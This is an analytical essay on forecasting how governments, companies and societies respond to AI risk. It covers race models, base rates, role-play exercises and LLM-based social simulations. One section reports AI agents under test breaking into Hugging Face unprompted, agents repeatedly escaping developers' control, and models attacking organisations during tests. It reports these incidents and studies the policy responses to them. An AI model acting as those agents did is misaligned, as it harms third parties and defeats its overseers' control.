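*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) gives a reason to expect funding to rise. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes worth more to them, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Catastrophic risk first rises with technology and then falls, and we may be living in a "time of perils", when we are able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on prevention.

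If a society turns towards safety as it grows richer, faster growth could be safer in the long run, because society would get through the dangerous period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that speeding up all technology typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly or the acceleration itself adds danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy may be an example of such a turn towards safety.

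According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the original model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Another objection, from the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, is that countries may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The spending after Sputnik fits this objection, since the United States, already wealthy, greatly increased its research budget largely because it feared falling behind.

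Safety funding may also come too late when the danger comes from AI. In Gan's model, it is better to concentrate safety spending early, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk in every later month and the danger ends once the transition is over. In Aschenbrenner's mechanism, safety spending instead rises as wealth grows. If AI is the main source of that wealth, much of it may arrive only after people have deployed the systems it was needed to make safe.

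## How governments and companies respond

Governments and AI companies also affect safety directly, by deciding which systems people may use and on what conditions. Forecasters have three main ways to predict those decisions:

- *Base rates.* The forecaster collects comparable past cases, such as earlier technology bills, and counts how often and how fast they led to the outcome in question. The result is a probability.
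- *Strategic models.* The modeller writes down what each developer or state wants and can do, then works out which choices would leave none of them with a reason to switch. The result is a claim about behaviour under those assumptions, for example that a bigger lead makes a developer more careful.
- *Role-played exercises.* Experts act as governments and laboratories in an invented future. The result is a record of what they did, which may include moves that nobody had thought to ask about.

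### Counting past cases

Only about 2% of the bills introduced in recent American Congresses became law, so a forecaster should start with a very low probability for any single AI bill, then adjust it for what is known about that bill. In July 2026 eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee, which put them ahead of most bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. But the 2% figure leaves out bills that become law as part of a larger one, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the package, said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

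It is often unclear which past cases are comparable to advanced AI. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Leading meant both deciding when training starts and stops and acquiring the finished system. The participants first saw data on 35 American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the past advances in AI.

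The participants' average forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The five base rates average 52%, so the participants evidently gave more weight to AI's own history, or to reasons why this case might differ. Some expected AI to move too fast for the government to launch a project in time. Three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's estimate, which suggests that missing information didn't fully explain their disagreement.

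Base rates are easier to use when there are many recent cases of the same kind, as there are for companies' release decisions. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These rates are sensible starting points for forecasting the next release, though a new law or a dispute with a regulator could quickly make them outdated.

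Counting laws also misses what governments do with powers they already have. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) describes how the Biden administration used a 1950 law in January 2024 to make some developers report safety test results before releasing a model. President Trump revoked the underlying order on the first day of his second term, then signed an order in June 2026 setting up voluntary government reviews before release. A base rate drawn from any one of those years would have predicted the others poorly.

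### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of competing AI developers. Each team is assigned a random skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, both between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

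Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that still keeps it ahead. This level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the lead and *e* is the enmity, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

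Averaging over all the skill levels that two teams could have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Everybody knows both teams' skill |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% |
| Half (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 42% |

Knowing more about skill levels makes the race more dangerous. Teams that can see they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so they keep undercutting each other. Extra teams also raise the risk of disaster. With complete enmity and no knowledge of skill, it rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. The risk falls if skill varies more, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. If skill ranges from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, two teams with complete enmity and full knowledge have a 23% chance of disaster.

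Nobody can measure *e*, so these percentages aren't forecasts of real risk. The model is more useful for predicting whether a policy would make developers more or less careful. A policy that widens the leader's advantage should make the leader more careful. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also expects a clear front-runner to have more time for safety work. A rule that makes developers publish their capabilities could make them less careful. However, the model leaves out regulators, who could use the published information, so it is a weak argument against such rules.

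The teams in the model also can't make agreements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. The model describes what happens if each company would slow down only when the others do, but they fail to find a way to check on each other.

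### Experts playing governments and laboratories

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Over several rounds they decide what research to fund and which policies to adopt, and facilitators decide the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Teams often reached international agreements but found them hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

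These findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, and their own beliefs about AI shape what happens in them. Players risk nothing by starting a race or signing a treaty. Forty-three games with a common rulebook are therefore much weaker evidence than 43 independent cases, and the share of games that end in a treaty isn't a reliable estimate of how likely a real treaty is.

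Some evidence from other fields suggests that role-play predicts decisions well. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green tested it on six real conflicts. Role-players' decisions matched what the parties did 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists' forecasts and 28% for people using unaided judgement. Acting out a dispute makes each side respond to the other's moves, which is hard for one person to imagine. But the parties in those conflicts faced familiar kinds of choices, whereas no government has yet had to respond to AGI.

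Other exercises explore possible futures without role-play. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development. It reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten types of scenario by removing those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and did not assign probabilities. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a workshop that did assign probabilities. Mixed teams of AI experts and professional forecasters turned scenarios into questions about government policy and cooperation between laboratories. Only five or six people answered each question, so one unusual view could shift the median noticeably.

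### When an accident opens a window

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a policy failure. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" in which policy may change. The idea goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that major change requires a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood at the same time. An accident can make people recognise a problem overnight, but a workable proposal usually takes years to prepare.

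Some accidents prompt more political action than others. In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts two American cases. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage, and the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete political results, because its effects were intangible and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. Surminski, studying New York City after Hurricane Sandy, found that how much action a disaster prompts may also depend heavily on earlier planning and on an organisation's capacity.

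Even when a crisis leads to a law, passing it can take more than a year. The Patriot Act followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 within seven weeks. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on company accounts, came eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and the Oil Pollution Act came almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill. Congress acted in all three cases, so they give some idea of how quickly laws can follow, but not of how often accidents lead to laws. Estimating that would require a list of all comparable accidents, including those forgotten because nothing followed.

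### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing them to. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The incident was a mixed case under the theory because it was sudden and alarming but caused no damage that the public could see.

Outside researchers responded first. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their review for the evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. METR has since called for independent investigators to have far more access after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this would include complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the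 ability to run the models involved.

OpenAI promised tighter controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day, Trump announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the agreement, each company should have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the agreement has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month.

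California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

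Three substantial bills on advanced AI had been proposed in Congress by 4 December, though none has become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

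Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, and that it is also interested in attacks by Anthropic's models on three organisations during tests. The Commission itself has said only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. An exemption for research may complicate any case, but KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act still requires providers of high-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

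### What the break-in caused

Dates alone make it look as though one accident set all this in motion. Much of it had begun earlier:

| Response | Already under way before July | What the break-in probably added |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review, 26 August | METR already evaluated AI models | The reason for this review |
| White House accord, 29 September | The order of 2 June on voluntary reviews before release | Pressure for internal controls and outside audits |
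| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Existing state law, and earlier complaints to OpenAI about its chatbots | The central allegation |
| Bills in Congress, as of 4 December | A 269-page draft of 4 June | New bills on AI agents, and perhaps stronger terms |
| Possible EU investigation | The AI Act and its penalties | One of the incidents to investigate |

The timing of a policy can be misleading about its cause, as with the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but its safety provisions came from a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published seven weeks earlier. The June order also came before the break-in. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Likewise, the Future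 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) connects companies' fuller safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

Other responses are more clearly linked to the break-in. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, cited it as their example. California's complaint centers on it, though the state also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents in tests more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California might eventually have sued OpenAI without the break-in, but the case would have been different. The state's attorney general had written to the company about its chatbots in September 2025, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, and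 at least eight states were already suing over harm to users.

The break-in's effect on the content of the bills is the hardest to judge. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws, and two of them go considerably further than the draft. The break-in is one possible reason for the change. Others are Anthropic's own incidents, a public warning from a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the industry leaders' call for a slowdown, and the midterm elections. Some of these may be reactions to the break-in, so treating them as entirely separate causes could understate its effect.

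If a prediction market on federal AI legislation had been open on both 20 and 22 July, the change in its price would have given a rough estimate of how much the disclosure added to the chance of legislation. Researchers who want to measure the effect of the next accident could set up similar markets now.

So far the case supports the theory's claims about attention and preparation. Institutions that already had legal powers or a draft could use them within months. It is too early to say whether the window will produce a law, because only four and a half months have passed since the disclosure, and of the three laws above, only the Patriot Act came sooner. The outcome may be closer to Three Mile Island's, because the damage was hard to see, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said legislation couldn't be rushed. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most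 of its measures wouldn't take effect for another 18 months.

### Even odds of a restriction

Shortly before the break-in, the LEAP panel forecast how governments would treat new AI systems. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release to the public for safety reasons. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

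The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities already existed. They also saw the EU's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments needn't act while companies hold back voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its publication.

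A crude base rate gives the same answer as the panel. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with no precedent, something that hasn't happened in *n* years has an *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) chance of happening in the next *m* years. No such restriction had occurred in the 3.5 years between ChatGPT's release and the survey, and 4.5 years remained until the end of 2030, so the chance is 4.5/(3.5 + 4.5 + 1), or 50%. The match is partly luck, because counting from early 2019, when OpenAI first held back a language model for fear of misuse, lowers the answer to about 35%.

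On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government acted on national security concerns about the models' ability to find software vulnerabilities, that it lifted its restrictions by 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned the next day. The intervention was about as forceful as any the panel could have had in mind, but it didn't count because the question was about *initial* releases and Fable 5 had come out on 9 June. The order might have settled the question if the government had issued it four days earlier, before that release.

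Then, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed the wider release, because the government had asked it to. This did affect an initial release, but OpenAI agreed to a request and received no order. Whether the two events count depends entirely on the wording:

| Question | Directive of 12 June | Request of 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| Will a government restrict an AI system's initial release? | No | Unclear |
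| Will a government order limits on access to an AI system? | Yes | No |
| Will government pressure delay or interrupt access to an AI system? | Yes | Yes |
| Will Congress pass a law restricting AI releases? | No | No |

Someone could therefore give 50% to the first question and well over 90% to the third without contradiction. A low forecast for a formal restriction may even reflect strong government influence, since officials don't need to issue orders if companies do what they ask. Mondaq suggests that the "voluntary" reviews in the June order may be close to mandatory in practice.

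Deadlines can mislead in the same way. In *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States would restrict foreign access to some generative AI services before 2026 at 1.9%. The June directive did something very similar less than six months after that deadline. In December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that the federal government would enact substantive AI legislation before the new year. That was reasonable with 26 days left, but it did not indicate how much the government would do without legislation in the following six months.

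To estimate *p*, the chance of a timely reaction in the earlier calculation, forecasters need a question about what governments achieve, whatever legal form the response takes. They could ask how likely it is that a government's order or request will keep a dangerous system from the public until its developer has fixed the problem. They could then ask separately about laws, orders and requests to learn which kind of response people expect and how easily the next administration could undo it.

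## Simulating a society's response by computer

An agent-based model simulates many individual decision-makers, lets them affect each other and records the overall pattern that emerges. Experts can play a government in an exercise, but nobody can gather a whole population for one or rerun the same years under a different policy. Agent-based models are an attempt to do both in software.

### Schelling's model of segregation

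The classic example is a model that the American economist Thomas Schelling used around 1970 to study segregated cities. The inputs are a grid with some empty squares, two equally large groups of people scattered over it at random, and one rule. People stay where they are if at least three of their eight neighbours belong to their own group. Otherwise they move to an empty square where that is true. The computer keeps applying the rule until nobody wants to move. The output is the final map and a summary, such as the average share of neighbours from the same group.

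Few people are unhappy at the start, because those with eight neighbours have four from their own group on average and only about 14% have fewer than three. But when someone moves away, their old neighbours from the same group each have one fewer neighbour like themselves, which can push one of them below three. The movers also settle where their group is already well represented. The groups end up living largely apart, although everyone would have accepted having five of their eight neighbours from the other group. Schelling found that segregation set in once people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves.

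A survey of these people would have found them tolerant. As in the earlier model of riots, the outcome depends on how people's decisions interact, which average preferences don't reveal. The method's main weakness is that the modeller has to invent the rule people follow, and nobody knows what rule they will follow when an AI system can do their job.

### Language models as the people

Researchers now often let a language model make the decisions instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a general system for doing this. Their simulation of Chicago shows the steps:

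1. *Create the population.* Each agent has a *persona*, a description of the person or household it represents. The researchers used census data to define 241 types of household, and 19,235 agents stand for the city's 2.65 million residents.
2. *Update the surroundings.* The program applies any scheduled events, such as new transit stations or a news report.
3. *Show each agent its situation.* The language model receives the persona, facts about the neighbourhood, any news that would reach the household, and a memory of the agent's recent actions.
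4. *Ask for a decision.* The model chooses between staying and moving to a particular district, and gives a reason.
5. *Combine the decisions.* The program carries out the moves, recalculates who lives where and returns to step 2.

Agents interact because each move changes what the others see in the next round. In simulations of social media, agents also read each other's posts.

Zhang and colleagues first tested language models on ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the average result of the original rules, three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. Individual runs of the original rules scored 0.911, because those runs vary by chance. This shows that language models can replace simple rules. The result is weaker evidence about people, because the rules are only guesses about how people behave, and the language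 models' training data probably included descriptions of all ten agent-based models.

The Chicago simulation used real data and measured segregation mainly by the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix. For Black and White residents, the index was 0.835 in the 2010 census. The researchers moved 15% of households at random, which lowered it to 0.716, and then let the agents decide on moves for 15 rounds. It rose to 0.782, a little over half of the way back. When the researchers took race out of the prompts, segregation fell further after the random moves. When they removed their own limits on how many households could move, it rose above the census figure. The direction of change therefore came from the language model, but where it stopped depended largely on the researchers' limits.

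*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) applies the method to AI itself, simulating a labour market in which employed workers choose whether to resist, migrate, upgrade their skills or exit. The program converts each worker's numerical exposure to AI into a sentence for the model. For medium exposure, the sentence is "You're worried but not yet panicking." The model therefore receives the worker's feelings as an input, although they are part of what a forecaster would want to find out.

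### Running the same years twice

To estimate the effect of a policy, researchers run one population with it and without it. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, both runs share a history up to some step. The program then introduces the intervention in one of them and lets both continue. For any outcome Y, such as unemployment,

effect at step *t* = Y in the run with the intervention − Y in the run without it.

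The program carries out the *do* operator literally, so hidden differences between the two populations can't explain the result. The result could still be due to chance, because both runs use new answers from the language model after the split, and those answers vary from one request to the next. Researchers therefore have to average over many pairs of runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments of this kind on universal basic income and hurricanes, which nobody could run on real populations.

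The difference is a causal effect only inside the simulation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that claims about the real world need outside evidence.

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tied such a simulation to real data. They gave a language model ten personas meant to represent the United Arab Emirates, told it how strict the country's COVID-19 restrictions were, and asked how likely each persona was to go to work, shop, use transit and so on. For each activity, they averaged the answers and converted the average into a prediction using a straight line fitted to phone location data from April 2020 to March 2021. They then compared the predictions for later dates with those of a standard statistical method. The table shows the typical error.

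| Activity | Statistical method | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Retail and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Grocery and pharmacy | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Time at home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report an average improvement of 20.7%. All of it comes from workplaces, where the statistical method did extremely badly. Across the other five activities, the simulated population's average error was 18% higher. The test also covered only ten dates.

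Koaik and colleagues then varied the strictness of the policy for one day in April 2020. At the actual strictness of 90 out of 100, 93% of the simulated people stayed at home. At 60, 73% did, and at 100, 95% did. These results are sensible, but anyone's guesses would probably be sensible too. Koaik and colleagues accept that the results establish plausibility, not causal effects.

### Right average, wrong people

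Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested whether a simulated population that matches a real one is a good stand-in for it. In an earlier experiment, hundreds of people had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each player earns more by defecting if the neighbour cooperates, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers put language models in the same networks with the same payoffs. They called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

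Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. A version of Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human data and reproduced the overall trend, an early fall in cooperation followed by a levelling off. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the researchers picked the model that fitted best.

Individual agents resembled human players much less closely. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The model's agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. The agents varied more on a less regular network, but identical players cooperating at random at the average human rate would still have matched the spread of human behaviour better. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. On the grid, the relationship between neighbours' cooperation and an agent's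 own choice after defecting was the reverse of the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved some of the figures but didn't correct the decision rules.

The decision rules matter most for counterfactuals, as an invented example shows. Suppose firms decide each year whether to audit their AI systems, and *s* is the share that did so last year. Real firms imitate each other and audit with probability 0.2 + 0.5*s*, while simulated firms leave auditing to others and audit with probability 0.6 − 0.5*s*. Both populations settle at 40%, so the simulation reproduces the real audit rate. If a subsidy then adds 0.1 to every firm's probability, the real rate rises to 60%, because each new auditor encourages others. The simulated rate rises to only about 47%, so the simulation underestimates the subsidy's effect by a factor of three.

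Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a simulation that matches aggregate behaviour may be informative for forecasting a limited outcome under conditions close to the benchmark. Forecasting how people will respond to an intervention also requires getting individual behaviour right, and an estimate of AI's net effect depends on that kind of forecast.

### Matching an effect of zero

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing simulated *effects* with effects measured in human experiments. In an archive of survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the real effects across 156 comparisons. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4 had 58 matches, but in 42 of those cases a prediction of no effect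 would also have matched, because the human effects were so small.

The other 16 matches are better evidence, because a simulation that ignored the treatment would have produced fewer than two of them by chance. GPT-4 therefore picked up something about how people respond. Shao and colleagues also simulated two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the effect on people's intentions in three of four tests, but predicting no effect would also have passed all of them. Beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.35 standard deviations among humans but by less than 0.07 in the simulation. If simulated citizens learn this little from each other, a simulation could miss a rapid change in opinion like the one in early 2020.

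### Prompts, models and variety

Small changes in wording can also alter a simulation's results more than a policy does, and it is hard to predict which changes will matter for which model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every persona described the agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. When the researchers wrote this as a bullet list instead of a paragraph, cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents fell by 76 percentage points. The same change produced a gap of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the game's history made little difference.

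Better models may not solve this. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models with published human studies in 30 tests. Each model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better. Some set-ups scored above 95 on individual tests of behaviour, but such scores probably reflect an exaggerated reaction more than an accurate one. On those tests, a simulation in which the treatment has no effect scores 50, and the score rises with the size of the simulated effect, regardless of how large the effect was among humans. To score above 95, agents must behave in the relevant way more than 60 times as often in one condition as in the other.

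Studies often find too little variety among simulated agents. According to the review in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026), simulated survey answers can match broad averages but vary less than real people's answers. Unusual people can decide a collective outcome, as in the earlier riot example, so a simulation with too many typical citizens could miss a protest movement against AI.

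More detailed personas help somewhat. Xia and colleagues used a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants to describe each person's fears and hopes about a home renovation, such as a higher rent or a warmer flat. Personas with these details predicted the tenants' answers better than demographic details alone. A similar survey about AI could ask workers what would stop them from retraining.

### Remembering the answer

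A language model may also reproduce the outcome of an event because its training data described the event. The model that simulated the Emirates came out years after the lockdowns, and Chicago's segregation is well known. When Shao and colleagues tested for this, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the two climate experiments in all 20 attempts, although it could not reproduce the key figure that participants had been shown.

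The best test uses events after the end of the model's training data, which the model can't have memorized. Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 manufacturing firms to predict a monthly index of American manufacturing over 32 such months. The average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for repeating the previous month's figure. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for market forecasts. Those percentages fit 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29. Another simulation, of household confidence, clearly beat the statistical methods it was compared with after the cutoff, but for only three months. These results are some evidence of skill, though not much.

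### Leaving out the institutions

Simulating individual people realistically is not enough to simulate a society realistically. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that rules, incentives and the flow of information often determine collective outcomes more than conversation does. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tests this in a small market. It keeps the number of agents, their costs and the value they place on the goods the same, changes only the trading rules, and finds that the results depend on those rules. A simulation of how society responds to AI therefore needs courts, regulators and company boards with realistic powers and delays. If the modeller assumes that a regulator can block a release within a week, the simulated society will look well prepared because of that assumption, not because of how the language model behaves.

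### Robustness audits and the defenders' reply

Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit a simulation before drawing conclusions from it. Researchers first state their claim and decide what would count as preserving it. They then change details that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona, followed by features of the design that might, such as the network or the language model. Finally, they report the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation, or inconclusive. The audit can be light if the simulation is only used to suggest hypotheses, but it needs to be the most demanding kind if the simulation is used to recommend a policy.

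Critics may object that every method is sensitive to something and that full audits take too many resources. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed standard checks for their own sensitivities, and that researchers can concentrate on the details most likely to affect their claim. A more serious limitation is that an audit can't show that a result is true. Changing the persona's layout barely affected DeepSeek's agents, but they could still be consistently wrong about people. Researchers therefore also need to compare the results with human data, preferably in a test that a prediction of zero would fail.

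The case for simulation doesn't depend on its replacing experiments with people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, despite their results, think that agents benchmarked against human data may be valuable for running larger simulations and exploring conditions that are hard to study with people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) follows this approach. Its agents read an ordinary news feed or one of four altered feeds, and the researchers compare the simulated effect of an intervention with the results of a field experiment with people. If a simulation passes this check, researchers can cheaply try many more feeds than a platform would test on its users, then test the most promising ones with people. Those later experiments can also catch the simulation's mistakes.

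### What could validate a simulation of AGI?

The defenders' argument works best for *interpolation*, which means predicting a case between those already observed. If we have observed a country's behaviour under restrictions of strictness 50 and 90, predicting its behaviour at 70 is interpolation. *Extrapolation* means predicting a case outside the observed range, where the same patterns may not hold. Li and Tao warn that even agents trained to imitate people may generalise poorly to such cases, which counterfactual simulations are often meant to predict.

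Simulating a society's response to AGI involves both interpolation and extrapolation. Workers have lost jobs to machines before, and governments have offered them retraining, so simulating one laid-off worker who is considering such an offer is close to interpolation, but simulating a society in which most workers lose their jobs within two years requires extrapolation. Forecasters also can't predict that society's response by adding up familiar decisions, because many decisions can interact to produce a result that forecasters wouldn't expect from any one of them, as in Schelling's model.

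In the pandemic study, fitting the model's answers to real data reduced the average error from 78 to 26. No such data exist for AGI, so a simulation of society's response to it also could not be calibrated. Language models have been trained on a great deal of fiction and speculation about AGI, and simulated citizens may follow familiar plots from it. Agreement between several models would be weak evidence that they are right, since they were trained on many of the same stories.

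Researchers could still test how well simulations extrapolate. They could fit a simulation to mild shocks and check it against a severe one. The pandemic study did something easier, because its calibration year already included a strict lockdown. Researchers could also publish a simulation's predictions of adoption, polls and new rules before each major AI release, and score them a year later. If the errors grew quickly as systems differed more from their predecessors, nobody should trust the simulation about AGI. If the errors stayed small, that would be the best evidence available for trusting it, although AGI could still be a bigger change than any release tested.

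Until somebody has done such tests, simulations of AGI, like role-played exercises, are most useful for suggesting reactions that forecasters hadn't considered. They can't yet supply *p*, the probability that institutions react in time. If institutions reacted in time in 30% of a thousand simulated runs, that figure would measure only the behaviour of one language model under one set of assumed rules, and a different persona layout might raise it to 80%.

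## Forecasts that change what they predict

People read forecasts about AI and act on them, so publishing a forecast can change the outcome. This effect, known as reflexivity, can make the forecast more or less likely to come true.

A *self-defeating* forecast leads people to prevent what it describes. In August 2026, more than 100 companies issued a warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks that may prove to be one. If enough organisations repair their systems in time, the attacks will do little damage and the warning will look exaggerated.

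A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps bring about what it predicts. If investors believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, they may pay for the data centres and researchers that make AGI by 2030 possible. The sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), used the term only for beliefs that are false at first and become true because people act on them.

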